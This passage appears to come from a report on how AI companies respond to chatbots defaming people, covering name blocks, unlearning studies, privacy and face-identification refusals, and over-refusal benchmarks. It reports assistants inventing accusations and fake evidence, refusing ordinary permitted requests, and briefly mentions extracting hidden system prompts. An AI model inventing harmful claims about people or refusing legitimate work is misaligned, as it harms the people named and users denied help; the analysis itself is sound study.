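The block stopped ChatGPT from repeating the accusation under Turley's usual name, and most people would probably rather be left out of its answers than be falsely accused in them. But OpenAI never gave Turley a choice, and the block also hid his books, columns and court appearances. Someone who saw the error message after reading about the harassment story might have wondered whether he had something to hide. He told The New York Times that it was "chilling" for academics to have a chatbot make false claims about them and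 then be "effectively erased" once they pointed out the mistake.

Turley also argues that executives have little motive to correct this kind of erasure, because they face no liability for it. He asks whether people should have a "positive right to be known" alongside the right to be forgotten, but admits that US law has no established precedent for one. Such a right would be hard to create because a court would have to order a company to talk about someone, and American courts are usually reluctant to tell publishers whom to include.

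Some of his column goes beyond the evidence. He writes that false stories by ChatGPT seem to be what the blocked names have in common, but no such story has surfaced about Faber or Mayer. He also says that ChatGPT reportedly still would not say Mayer's name, although OpenAI had lifted that block about two weeks earlier. He concedes that he remained visible on other websites and AI systems, so "erased" applies only to ChatGPT.

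On April 25, 2025, MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, reported that ChatGPT still answered "Who is Jonathan Turley?" with the same error message. The group blamed political bias, because ChatGPT readily discussed Nina Jankowicz, a former Biden administration official with whom Turley has often disagreed. But Turley doubts that OpenAI was retaliating for his opinions, and bias against conservatives would not explain why ChatGPT blocked the names of an Australian mayor and an Italian regulator.

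That appears to be the latest published test of any of the names. OpenAI has replaced its models several times since then, but the filter had stayed in place through earlier replacements because it was not part of a model. It is therefore uncertain whether ChatGPT can say all five remaining names in December 2026.

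## Why blocking a name can leave the false statement in place

A name block changes what one product displays. The model behind it can still produce the false statement, and users may see it if they phrase the question differently or use another product built on the same model. Robby Starbuck says both happened at Meta, which he sued about six months before he sued Google.

### Starbuck's complaints to Meta

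Starbuck's account comes from the *Complaint* his lawyers, Krista Baughman, Andrew Russell and Lindsey Gellar, filed in Delaware on April 29, 2025. The case settled before any court tested his account, though a Meta executive publicly conceded part of it.

On August 5, 2024, an X user replied to Starbuck with a screenshot of a Meta AI response that placed him at the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. Starbuck says he was at home in Tennessee during the riot. When he questioned Meta AI himself, its response added the claim that he had a misdemeanor arrest over the riot. He says he has never faced a criminal charge. That afternoon he tagged Mark Zuckerberg and other Meta executives in a post on X. His lawyer also sent Meta's chief legal officer a letter with screenshots.

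Meta's outside lawyer answered on August 8 that the company was investigating. The next day, a second reply from a Facebook support address suggested that Starbuck contact whoever had posted the content, although Meta's own product had written it. The second reply reads like a form letter for complaints about users' posts, and Meta may not have had a separate procedure for complaints about its assistant.

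Meanwhile, other people were getting answers from Meta AI stating that Starbuck had entered the Capitol and filmed inside. On August 23, Meta's lawyer said in a phone call that the company had made "enhancements" to prevent inaccurate answers about him. She also pointed to Meta AI's disclaimer and said Meta considered the matter closed.

Starbuck alleges that in early December Meta AI told a relative and a colleague of his that he had been at the riot. The answer to the relative mentioned that Starbuck denied taking part, then referred to photos and videos that supposedly showed him there. If the screenshots are genuine, Meta AI had information about his denial and invented evidence against it.

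By April 11, 2025, Meta AI's website was answering questions about Starbuck with "Sorry, I can't help you with this request right now." He believes this was how Meta eventually dealt with his complaint. It is unclear when the company introduced the refusal, but it was probably after the December answers.

### Two ways around the block

That same month Starbuck asked Meta AI who was credited with changing diversity policies at IBM, Walmart and Tractor Supply. Meta AI named him, and in its next answer it said he had been involved in the riot. ChatGPT's filter would have stopped the first answer, because it looked for names in what ChatGPT wrote. Meta's block apparently worked only when the name appeared in the user's question.

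People often ask about someone by description, particularly when they have forgotten the name or never knew it. A block that checks only the question for a name will miss these requests. Parvini (2025), in *Robby Starbuck files defamation lawsuit against Meta*, also reports Starbuck's complaint that Meta still included his name in news stories, so users could ask a follow-up question about him. Meta could have closed both gaps by checking answers too, but then an answer about corporate diversity policy might have stopped at his name.

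Users could also get around the block by using the voice version of Meta AI, which Meta had launched for its apps in September 2024. Starbuck learned of it in April 2025, when a colleague told him it was saying that he had promoted Holocaust denial and pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor over the riot. He tried it and recorded similar answers. When he asked whether he was fit to be around children, it suggested that the authorities consider taking away his parental rights. His question invited that kind of answer, so the answer is weak evidence of what an ordinary user would hear. But his colleague had already heard the claims about the guilty plea and Holocaust denial.

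The most likely explanation is that Meta had added the refusal to its website but not to the voice feature, much as OpenAI filtered ChatGPT but not its products for developers. Starbuck's lawyers blame Meta for leaving the lies in its training data, but the data may not have contained them, since a model can generate an accusation that nobody wrote. Either way, a refusal on the website would not have changed what the model tended to output about him elsewhere.

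The refusal also made the remaining problem harder to notice. An employee who checked on the complaint by typing Starbuck's name into the website would have seen no false statement and could reasonably have concluded that the problem was solved.

This matters for Meta's legal risk as well as for Starbuck's reputation. He sued over six answers that Meta AI gave to other people after his first letter. Five were from August and December 2024. The sixth was the voice feature's answer to his colleague on April 21, 2025, ten days after the screenshot of the refusal. The block may have kept the accusation from reaching some people, but Starbuck could still argue that Meta had known about the falsehood for more than eight months and was still publishing it.

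### What a refusal suggests to users

Starbuck argues that the block made the damage worse. He says Meta AI's "evasive responses" invite users to wonder what he did to get banned, and cast "a shadow of impropriety" over him.

He offers no evidence that anyone drew that conclusion. The message is only that the assistant can't help "right now", which sounds more like a technical fault than a judgment about him. As with Turley, the argument is stronger for people who have already seen the accusation and ask the assistant to check it, because they get no denial. Two posts on X with screenshots of the accusation had about 2,300 views in total when he sued, so this group was probably small, though it may have included people who mattered to his work.

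A more informative refusal would remove much of the suspicion. Meta AI could have told users that it had given false information about Starbuck and so would not answer questions about him. Meta had an obvious reason not to write this, since Starbuck could have quoted it in court.

Starbuck says he originally wanted things other than money, including an easy way to report false information about a person, a public explanation of the error, and a correction that did not permanently remove him from Meta AI. The injunction he requested would have stopped Meta AI from repeating statements that a court had found defamatory, but still allowed it to discuss him.

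Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, replied publicly on the day of the lawsuit, after Starbuck posted a video about it. In the post, which appears in The Hill's *Meta executive apologizes after conservative activist Robby Starbuck sues*, Kaplan called the situation "unacceptable" and apologized that "the fix we put in place didn't address the underlying problem". His apology is the best evidence that the block, or whatever else Meta had tried, was inadequate. Starbuck's lawyer had demanded a public apology in August 2024, but Meta gave one only after Starbuck, who has a large following, sued and posted the video.

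The two sides settled that August, saying in a joint statement quoted by KION that they had resolved the matter "to our mutual satisfaction". According to Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim*, they agreed to work together on reducing political bias and the risk of hallucinations. Attitude, a British LGBTQ+ magazine, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Starbuck would advise Meta on political bias, and adds that Meta did not disclose whether it had paid him. LGBTQ+ groups criticized the arrangement. Advice on bias has little to do with the failure Starbuck had described, since a company can make its model politically balanced and still forget to apply a fix to its voice feature.

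### Copilot and the court reporter

Martin Bernklau had covered criminal trials around the German city of Tübingen for years. In 2024 he asked Microsoft's Copilot about himself, and it described him as a child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a con man who preyed on widows. These descriptions belonged to defendants in trials he had reported on. According to Heise's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, Copilot also gave his address, his phone number and, on request, directions to his home.

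Bernklau first went to prosecutors, who declined to bring charges because no real person had written the accusations. The Bavarian data-protection office then contacted Microsoft, and the false statements disappeared, but Bernklau told The Register that this "only lasted three days" (*Microsoft Bing Copilot accuses reporter of crimes he covered*, 2024). After that, Copilot seemed to block his name completely, but he said the results had been changing daily, even hourly, for three months.

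Microsoft does not appear to have kept the block for long. The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered* reports that when its writer asked who Bernklau was, Copilot drew on a report by the German broadcaster SWR to explain that an AI system had falsely labeled him a criminal. A test on September 22, 2024, gave a similar result. In Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), the computing lecturer Simon Thorne says Microsoft had engineered the reply as an automatic response to explain the error and clear Bernklau.

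Thorne may be right, but Copilot could have produced much the same answer by summarizing the news coverage, without any special effort by Microsoft. His article also wrongly says that Mark Walters successfully sued OpenAI, which makes it less reliable. Whichever explanation is correct, the answer was better for Bernklau than no answer, because someone who had seen the accusation could learn that it was false.

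The correction has a drawback, because anyone who asks Copilot about Bernklau's articles may now learn first that it once called him a child abuser. He hesitated for a long time before speaking to the press, knowing that publicity would spread the slander, and did so only after his other options had failed. The publicity may be acceptable for someone in his position, but a person might well prefer a block if only two or three people have seen the accusation against them.

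Neither remedy addressed the cause, which was apparently that Copilot confused people who appear in crime reports with people who commit crimes. Bernklau also asked Copilot about a judge he knew in Tübingen, and it named the judge as the perpetrator in a sexual abuse case that the judge had decided a few weeks earlier. Blocking Bernklau's name does not protect the judge, or any lawyer, expert witness or reporter whose name often appears near descriptions of crimes. Bernklau's attempt at legal action initially failed, according to *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes* (Ibrahim, 2026).

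### Google's withdrawal of Gemma

Google responded to a complaint about its Gemma model by removing the whole model from one of its products. Gemma is a family of models whose weights, the numbers that determine a model's behavior, anyone can download. In the fall of 2025, someone asked it whether Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had been accused of rape. According to a letter to Google that her office published, Gemma invented a state trooper who had accused her of pressuring him for prescription drugs and of non-consensual acts. It set the story during a 1987 campaign for the state senate, although she ran in 1998, and it linked to news articles that did not exist.

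On October 31 Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out its models. VentureBeat reports that Google said it wanted "to prevent confusion", since AI Studio was for developers and users had to confirm that they were. Google said people had been using Gemma there to ask factual questions, which it had not intended the model to answer. Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) notes that developers could still reach Gemma through the API.

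Removing Gemma from AI Studio was both too broad and too narrow compared with a name block. People who used it there to draft text or test prompts lost access because of an answer about one senator. But the model was unchanged, so anyone with a downloaded copy could still get the same accusation from it. *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025) describes a second letter in which Blackburn made this objection. She wrote that developers had already put the same weights into hundreds of applications. Google could not add a filter to those copies.

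Blackburn also pointed out that Gemini, Google's main assistant, did not repeat the accusation when asked the same question, and took this as proof that Google knew how to prevent such errors. Gemini's answer shows that Google could avoid this error, but not that Gemini is safe for everyone, since Starbuck's suit against Google includes accusations that he says came from Gemini. Blackburn concluded that Google should shut its models down until it can control them, but a shutdown would harm users far more than the errors do.

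The Gemma family later returned to AI Studio. The Next Web (2026) reported in April that two versions of the new Gemma 4 were available there. By then people had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants.

### What each remedy changes

These cases involve several different remedies, and companies have others. The table compares six by where they act in the system.

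| Remedy | Where it acts | What it removes | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | On the finished text, in each product that has one | Any answer containing the listed name or claim | Accurate answers, and answers about people with the same name |
| System-prompt instruction | In the hidden instructions before the user's question | The claim or topic, when the model complies | Little, but the model may ignore it or reveal it |
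| Training to refuse a name | In the model | Most answers about the person | Answers about other people |
| Unlearning | In the model | Ideally, the information itself | Answers about other people, and sometimes the model's general ability |
| Answering from cited sources | In a search before the answer | Claims that the sources contradict | Answers about people with few or misleading sources |
| Saying "I don't know" | In the model's training | Guesses | Some correct answers, if the model becomes too cautious |

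A company has to add a filter or instruction to every product, and Meta's voice feature shows how easily it can miss one. Changes to the model apply wherever the model is used, including in downloaded copies if the company makes the changes before people download it.

An instruction can be more precise than a block on a name. Meta could have told its model that Starbuck was not at the Capitol on January 6 and still let it discuss his films. This would be practical for a few people, but a company with thousands of complaints could not include every correction with every question. It would have to look up the relevant correction when a name came up. There is also some risk of a leak. Zittrain notes in his article for the Berkman Klein Center that users sometimes manage to extract these hidden instructions, and a leaked list of people and the crimes they did not commit would seriously embarrass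 everyone on it.

### Training a model to refuse a name

Researchers have tried to put the block inside the model. In *Learning to Refuse*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) wanted a model to stop answering questions about certain people while still answering questions about everyone else. They presented this as a form of unlearning (changing a trained model so that it no longer produces certain information).

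The researchers had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 2,492 people who have Wikipedia pages. They then tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and kept the 466 people about whom it answered at least 80 percent of the questions correctly. A tenth of these people formed the "forget set", about whom the model should stop answering questions, and the rest formed the "retain set".

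For each question about someone in the forget set, the researchers replaced the correct answer with a refusal that included the name, such as "I'm afraid I can't help with inquiries about [name]." They trained the model on these pairs. To create more examples, they took questions about other people and swapped in names from the forget set, again with refusals as the answers. They also swapped in names from the retain set, but paired those questions with the original model's answers, so that the model would learn to refuse questions about only the people in the forget set.

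They measured the result with two scores, each multiplied by 100 here:

- Forget score = 1 − (accuracy after training ÷ accuracy before), for people in the forget set.
- Retain score = accuracy after training ÷ accuracy before, for people in the retain set.

A perfect method would score 100 on both. The next table shows some of the results on questions the researchers held back from training. "Safeguard" means they also trained the model on examples about people in the retain set. One version of the safeguard rewarded the model for answering correctly about them, and the other penalized it for departing from the original model's predictions.

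| Answer taught for the forget set | Safeguard | Forget score | Retain score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with the name | None | 100.00 | 0.06 |
| "I don't know" | None | 96.46 | 3.16 |
| "I don't know" | Stay close to the original model | 96.21 | 52.01 |
| Refusal with the name | Stay close to the original model | 93.69 | 67.82 |
| Refusal with the name | Reward right answers | 81.06 | 76.25 |

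Without a safeguard, the model learned to refuse questions about nearly everyone. With the safeguard that scored better on forgetting, it still lost about a third of its correct answers about people it was supposed to keep discussing. The last method in the table preserved more of those answers, but the model also revealed more of what it was supposed to forget. The damage was mostly limited to questions about people. With the method that scored 93.69 on forgetting, the model's average on five general language tests fell only from 62.49 to 60.80.

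Putting the name in the refusal helped, because "I don't know" gave the model less indication of whom the rule covered. The researchers were training the model to claim ignorance of facts it had just stated correctly. This is a different and less honest task than teaching models to admit real ignorance, so the result does not count against that kind of training in general.

Shortening the forget set to 1 percent of the 466 people, or about five, did not help, and the retain score fell to 28.46. This happened because Liu and colleagues used only as many examples from the retain set as from the forget set, so a short forget set also meant few examples of answering questions about other people. A company could use many more retain examples. But if it quickly trained its model to refuse questions about five complainants without adding them, it could make the model much less useful for questions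 about everyone else.

The team also tested methods that try to weaken the model's memory instead of teaching it to refuse. The most direct one, gradient ascent, trains the model to make the correct answers less likely. The model then produced meaningless text about people in the forget set, and without a safeguard, its average on the general tests fell to 28.87. A gentler method, negative preference optimization, kept a retain score of 87.60 with the stay-close safeguard, but its forget score was only 30.30. The methods that worked best taught the model to decline, and a model that declines may still contain the information.

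These experiments used an eight-billion-parameter model from 2024, so the numbers are a poor guide to what a leading company could achieve in 2026. A more lasting problem is that the test counts every lost correct answer as a success, whereas Starbuck wanted one false claim removed and the accurate answers left alone. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate harmful details about a person from harmless ones. The training also ties the refusal to a name, so a question about the man who changed diversity policies at Walmart might get past it, as it got past Meta's block.

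### Correcting the answer with sources

Starbuck's lawyers included two examples of the kind of answer he wanted. When a user asked ChatGPT whether he had been at the Capitol, it searched news reports, court records and NPR's database of more than 1,500 federal riot defendants. It found no credible evidence against him and traced the accusation to Meta AI. xAI's Grok gave a similar answer. Both assistants cleared him of the accusation while discussing him freely.

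Those answers are weaker evidence that other companies were more careful than Meta, because Starbuck had by then publicly denied the story and the assistants could cite his denial. Meta's lawyer claimed in August 2024 that other AI tools were giving answers like Meta AI's. Starbuck says he knows of none and suspects that any others had picked up the falsehood from Meta. The screenshots are from later, so they don't show who is right about the answers other tools were giving at the time.

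This remedy depends heavily on publicity. Starbuck had a large audience and Bernklau's case had been covered on television, so an assistant could find a correction. A search for someone like Arve Hjalmar Holmen, before his complaint became news, would have found neither a report of a murder nor a denial. The assistant would have had to take the lack of reports as a reason to say it knew of no such crime. That inference is usually sound for a child murder in Norway, which newspapers would certainly have covered, but weaker for a minor fraud conviction.

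Sources can also mislead the assistant. Heise argues that supplying Bernklau's articles to Copilot would not have corrected its mistake, because those articles describe many crimes and have his name at the top. And an assistant may cite sources that don't support its answer. Copilot's correct answer to The Decoder cited videos about the Nuremberg trials and a soccer player singing the national anthem. Only the fourth link led to anything by Bernklau, so a user who checked the first three would have had little reason to believe the correction.

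For a public figure with plenty of reliable coverage, a sourced answer is probably the best of the six remedies, with a filter for the specific false claim as a backup. Where sources are scarce, "I don't know" is better than a block because it is true and does not suggest that the company is hiding something. Bernklau is somewhere in between, and the right answer about him changed after SWR reported his case.

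### A public record of interventions

Users could judge these remedies better if they knew when a company had applied one. Zittrain argues that companies should disclose how they alter their models' answers, because the changes can involve social and moral judgments as well as technical ones. In his example, someone who asks a chatbot what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 can't tell whether the company has left the answer alone, corrected an error in it, or changed it under pressure from the Chinese government. When Zittrain asked this question in 2024, ChatGPT, Grok and Claude all gave straightforward accounts, but he couldn't see whether or how their makers had altered the answers.

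His model for disclosure is Lumen, a database of legal complaints and removal requests that the Berkman Klein Center has run since 2002. It records, almost as they happen, the changes Google makes to its search results because of legal demands over copyright and some other issues. Urban and colleagues used it to study copyright takedowns. With a similar record for chatbots, researchers could count the names each company blocks and check whether it ever unblocks any. Someone might also have asked OpenAI why Brian Hood's name was still on its list months after he dropped his threat to sue.

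The objection to publicly listing blocked names is privacy. Zittrain himself notes that Lumen does not yet cover Google's privacy removals, "given the complications there". An entry stating that OpenAI had blocked Holmen's name because ChatGPT accused him of murdering his sons would have spread the accusation much further than ChatGPT had. An entry that gave no reason would still prompt people to look for one. A complete list would also help anyone who wanted to cut off other people's chats by planting a listed name in a document. Zittrain says companies can combine disclosure with safeguards against such misuse, but he does not describe those safeguards.

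As a compromise, a company could publish each intervention's date, type and reason without the name, and let an independent auditor see the full list. It could add the name if the person agreed. Users would then have known that OpenAI blocked names, and roughly how many, though not why ChatGPT stopped at "David Faber". Politicians and other officials might need a stricter rule, since the public has a stronger interest in knowing when one of them has persuaded a company to remove something.

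A record kept by companies would still leave out much of what happens to open models. Google could report that it had removed Gemma from AI Studio, but it cannot know what the makers of 100,000 variants have changed. Zittrain sees some benefit in having many models, because people may trust each one less and a bad answer may do less harm. But he also expects bad answers to be harder to correct, since no single company could fix them all.

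## Refusals to discuss or identify private people

A company can block or correct answers about a particular person only if it knows those answers are a problem. For everyone else, it needs a general rule about private people, an approach France's data-protection regulator also prefers to a list of names. An assistant that follows such a rule may refuse to give someone's address or court record, say whether a rumor about them is true, or identify them from a photograph alone. These refusals don't all protect the same people, even though they can sound alike.

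### Four kinds of request

A refusal to give a home address mainly protects the person who lives there. Someone hiding from a violent former partner is in more danger if the assistant gets the address right, so better accuracy would not protect them. The company also avoids blame for an attack, but here its interest is the same as the person's.

Court records differ from other information about private people because courts publish them partly so that people can check on one another. When an assistant refuses to discuss these records, the user loses information that anyone may see at the courthouse. The refusal gives the person named some privacy, which matters most when the record is old or trivial. It also protects the company from attributing the record to the wrong person, as Bing did when it confused a technologist with a convicted terrorist.

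Suppose a user asks whether a particular teacher has assaulted a student. If the assistant has no source, declining to answer protects the teacher from an invented accusation, the user from believing it, and the company from a defamation suit. Answering "I found no reliable report of that" would protect them almost as well and give the user more information. If a newspaper has reported a conviction, a refusal still protects the company, but it leaves parents worse informed.

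If an AI assistant named strangers in photographs, anyone with a phone could find out who attended a protest or sat in a clinic's waiting room. Refusing to name them prevents this and also avoids legal risk for the company under biometric data laws. But it makes the assistant less useful to blind users, who may want to know who is in front of them.

Of the four kinds of refusal, refusing to discuss a public record is the most likely to be defensive, and refusing to give an address is the least likely.

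### OpenAI's privacy rule

OpenAI sets out its rule on private information in the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The company trains its models to follow this document and evaluates them against it, according to *Our approach to the Model Spec*. The October 2025 version forbids the assistant from providing private or sensitive information about people, "even if the information is available somewhere online" (OpenAI, 2025). Neither users nor developers who build products on the model can override the rule.

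What counts as private depends partly on context. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user in Toronto asks for the mayor's phone number and email address. The assistant should give her office contact details but decline a request for her personal cell phone number. In another example, a user asks for a list of real estate agents in Plano, Texas. OpenAI considers it a mistake to refuse on privacy grounds, because the agents advertise their contact details to get business.

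In a third example, a user who wants to propose a partnership with a company called Acme asks for every employee's email address, home address, phone number, Social Security number and credit card details. The assistant should withhold the private details and suggest another way to approach the company. Replying only "Sorry, I can't help with that" also breaks OpenAI's rules, because the assistant could still help with the user's legitimate purpose.

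OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since then, including on October 29, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 text with an earlier version and judged the two similar overall. In the newer text, OpenAI puts more emphasis on "exposing private personal information or violating applicable laws" when it explains the purpose of its highest-level rules. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

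Other parts of the product can also cause refusals. A developer can use the system prompt to add narrower limits, such as telling a bank's assistant to discuss only the account holder. Some companies also run an input classifier, software that checks the user's request and can stop it before or while the model answers. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) measured the classifier's effect on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. The classifier blocked 17.4 percent of the prompts sent to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2 percent. Retraining the model to be less cautious would therefore have left nearly three quarters of these refusals in place.

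### When public figures are off limits too

OpenAI's rule lets the assistant give information about public figures if the information is generally public and unlikely to cause harm. Google set a much broader restriction in 2024, when it limited Gemini's answers about elections and candidates. Gemini sent many users who asked about candidates to Google Search, and in early 2025 it still declined to answer some basic questions about political figures.

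Privacy cannot explain these limits, because a candidate has no privacy interest in keeping voters from learning which office she is running for. They may have protected some voters from wrong answers about candidates or polling dates, which do the most damage shortly before a vote. They also protected Google from accusations of bias and disputes with governments, which probably explains them better than fear of defamation suits does. Public figures have difficulty winning such suits in the United States, and simply stating who holds an office is hardly defamatory.

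Sending users to a search engine is at least better than showing them an unexplained error, because it tells them where to look. But Google also ran the search engine, so the restriction kept the claims out of Google's own words while anyone willing to click could still find the same politicians within seconds.

### How OpenAI came to restrict faces

OpenAI's *GPTV System Card* (2023) describes its work with Be My Eyes, an organization that makes tools for blind and low-vision people. In March 2023 the two began developing an assistant that could describe the user's surroundings. Users wanted it to describe faces as well as objects, and OpenAI had to decide how much it should tell them.

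Sandhini Agarwal, an OpenAI policy researcher, told The New York Times that the model could identify public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page. It did not match faces against pictures from across the internet as Clearview AI and PimEyes do, according to Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous*. The Times article, which also appeared in Deccan Herald as *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces*, warned of legal trouble in places such as Illinois and Europe, where companies need people's consent to use biometric information, including a faceprint (a set of measurements that can identify a face). OpenAI also worried that the model would make inappropriate comments about someone's gender or emotional state.

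AI companies face a particular risk in Illinois because its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 lets individuals sue. They can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, without proving any other harm. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a suit under this law over software that suggested names for faces in photos. A user who uploads a picture of a crowd cannot consent on behalf of everyone in it, and the AI company has no practical way to ask the others.

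It is debatable whether a model that only describes a photo creates a faceprint, but a company can avoid testing this in court by making the model refuse.

OpenAI's first limits covered much more than naming strangers. Be My Eyes told users in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (September 2023) that OpenAI's software might blur faces or leave out descriptions of them. Blind users were frustrated because sighted people get this information just by looking, and asking whether a friend is smiling isn't an attempt to identify anyone. Be My Eyes accepted that OpenAI had legitimate privacy reasons and also mentioned the "complicated legal issues" around identification. OpenAI's system card cites privacy, privacy law, and the risk of bias.

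The public version of GPT-4 would not name even famous people or say whether two photos showed the same person, according to Understanding AI's *We need to talk about facial recognition*. Privacy seems a weak reason to avoid recognizing a film star, but a complete ban was simpler and legally safer than a ban on naming only private people. A model has to recognize a face before it can tell whether the person is famous, and the Illinois consent rule has no exception for celebrities.

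*VISTA* (2026) suggests that companies have since relaxed their limits on describing people. It tested six mostly older models on photos of people from five demographic groups. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini refused at most 1.6 percent of the time for any group, and three other models had similarly low refusal rates. The remaining two refused often, and at different rates for different groups. Qwen2-VL refused for 50.8 percent of photos of Asian people and 35.4 percent of photos of Black people, usually explaining that people should not be judged by their appearance. This would have made it less useful to a blind person who wanted descriptions of photos of Asian relatives.

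Some companies would like to offer features that name strangers, but this is still contentious. Dellinger (2026), in *Meta Removes Face-Recognition System From Its Smart Glasses, Is Mad About it*, reports that in June Wired found code in Meta's AI app for "NameTag", a feature designed to tell people wearing Meta's smart glasses who they were looking at. Meta had not activated the feature, and reportedly removed the code the day after Wired's article. By then, people had downloaded the app to more than 50 million devices.

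### How often do models refuse?

The most detailed measurements of refusals to identify people come from *MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested more than 50 models that accept images as well as text. To avoid exposing real people, the researchers created 40 fictional ones, each with ten images and a written profile. They then asked models, in English and Chinese, to link these images and personal details. A model might have to decide whether two pictures showed the same person, or work from a face to a location and then to an identity.

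The researchers counted a refusal as a failure to reveal private information, and separately calculated each model's accuracy when it did answer. The table shows their results for six models or model families on the tasks that required linking information to a person.

| Model | Refused | Correct, counting refusals as failures | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45% | 46% | 91% |
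| GPT-4o | 39% | 56% | 92% |
| QvQ-72B | 9% | 63% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4% | 83% | 87% |
| Qwen3-VL | 1% | 87% | 88% |
| Llama 4 | 0% | 84% | 85% |

GPT-5 looks like one of the weakest models in the middle column, but it was among the most accurate when it answered, so its refusals limited what a user could learn from it more than any lack of ability did. On average across all the models, only about 3 to 4 percent of requests to recognize or extract private details were refused, and between 4 and 11 percent of requests to link details to a person, depending on the task.

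All 40 people were fictional, so the test can't show whether a model treats a senator differently from a schoolteacher. It also has no requests with a plainly good purpose, such as a blind person asking which relative is in a family photo, and a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score.

Other tests measure the opposite risk, over-refusal, in which an assistant refuses requests it could have answered without harm. Two of these tests, XSTest and OR-Bench, include privacy questions among prompts on many other subjects. *Door-in-the-Face Requests* found that recent models consistently refused only 0.4 to 2.8 percent of XSTest's harmless prompts, but 15.2 to 45.2 percent of those in FalseReject, a newer and harder test. These rates combine all the subjects in a test, so a model could do well overall and still refuse most of the privacy questions.

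The refusal rate also depends on how refusals are counted. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* used both a search for typical refusal phrases at the start of an answer and a judge who assessed the whole answer. Across all the prompts in the study, the phrase search gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8 percent, while the judged rate was 20.9 percent, because the model often apologized and then helped. For Claude Opus 5, the phrase search found only 7.0 percent, compared with a judged rate of 11.5 percent, because it missed refusals that were worded conversationally.

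The newest figures on personal information come from *FORGETMENOT* (2026), a November audit of what AI agents reveal from their memories. The agents refused 31.3 percent of the time when the information would identify someone, the highest rate for any type, and 4.8 percent of the time when it was only a preference. Gemini cited a privacy or safety policy in 27.5 percent of cases, more than any other agent. That is much higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash's 4 percent in *MultiPriv*, but the tasks and products were different. Neither figure reliably shows how cautious Google is in general.

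*FORGETMENOT* also shows that a refusal rate can mislead. The agents withheld information in 69.5 percent of cases when they kept their long-term memory, and in 85.8 percent under another setting. The researchers warn against treating the increase as greater caution, since an agent can't reveal information it no longer has.

### Can refusal rates reveal a motive?

A refusal could result from concern for a stranger, fear of a lawsuit or clumsy training, and a refusal rate doesn't show which. The model's own explanation is little help either. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined the reasons models gave for refusing and found that most models mainly used ethical language. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 92 percent of its refusals, while the older GPT-4o gave no reason in 92 percent of its own. But a company worried about Illinois law could easily train a model to cite respect for privacy, and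 a company that cared deeply about privacy could train one to refuse without giving a reason.

Still, legal fear alone is hard to square with some of the variation in *MultiPriv*. GPT-5 refused about 30 percent of the linking tasks when set to reason briefly and 68 percent when set to reason at length. Longer reasoning would not have more than doubled OpenAI's legal exposure. At its medium setting, GPT-5 refused 56 percent of the tasks in Chinese and 43 percent in English. Google has to obey the same Illinois law as OpenAI, yet Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly refused at all. Much of the difference probably comes from how each company trained its models, and some of it may be accidental.

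Company documents are better evidence of motive. Naftiko's *OpenAI Model Spec* reproduces the opening of OpenAI's document, which lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its aims, alongside preventing serious harm to users and others. OpenAI's system card mentions the law directly when it discusses faces, so legal risk was one of the company's reasons for limiting face identification. There is no comparable evidence about the rule on home addresses, and the danger to the person is reason enough for it.

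### A stalker and a tenant

Suppose a man asks an assistant for the current address of a woman who moved away last year. He says they were friends at college. The assistant can't check this, and a stalker would tell the same story. If he is honest, a refusal does him little harm, because he can write to her through a mutual friend or on social media, and the assistant can offer to help with the message. That also lets the woman decide whether to reply.

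A tenant about to pay a large deposit may want to know whether the landlord has been sued for keeping deposits. The landlord may be a private person in most respects, but renting out apartments is a business, like selling houses. If the assistant refuses to answer, the tenant may lose the deposit, and the landlord avoids a question that court records could answer.

A rough calculation helps to separate the two cases. Let *p* be the share of people making a request who mean harm, *H* the extra harm each could do with an answer, and *B* what each honest user loses from a refusal. Refusing does more good than harm when *p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*, or equivalently when *p* > *B* ÷ (*B* + *H*).

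The following figures are invented. If a refusal costs an honest friend $5 and an answer lets a stalker do $50,000 of harm, the assistant should refuse if more than about 1 in 10,000 people asking are stalkers. If refusing to share a landlord's lawsuit record costs an honest tenant $500 and misuse of the record would cost the landlord $2,000, the assistant should refuse only if more than 1 in 5 people asking mean harm. Few people looking up a landlord's lawsuits are likely to mean harm, so the assistant should probably answer them.

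The tenant's request carries a risk of error because landlords share names with other people. The assistant can reduce that risk by linking to the court record, checking that the case concerns the right property, and explaining that a lawsuit's claims are only allegations until a court rules on them. Asking for deposit cases that name the landlord is also safer than asking "Is my landlord a crook?"

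If the assistant still refuses, the tenant may be able to get help by copying the record into the chat. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec allows the assistant to summarize or translate restricted material that the user has supplied, on the reasoning that the user already has it. The exception doesn't cover links, because the assistant would have to fetch the material itself. This seems backward for a court record, since an assistant that opens the official page is less likely to work from an altered or incomplete copy.

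### If the facts are already online

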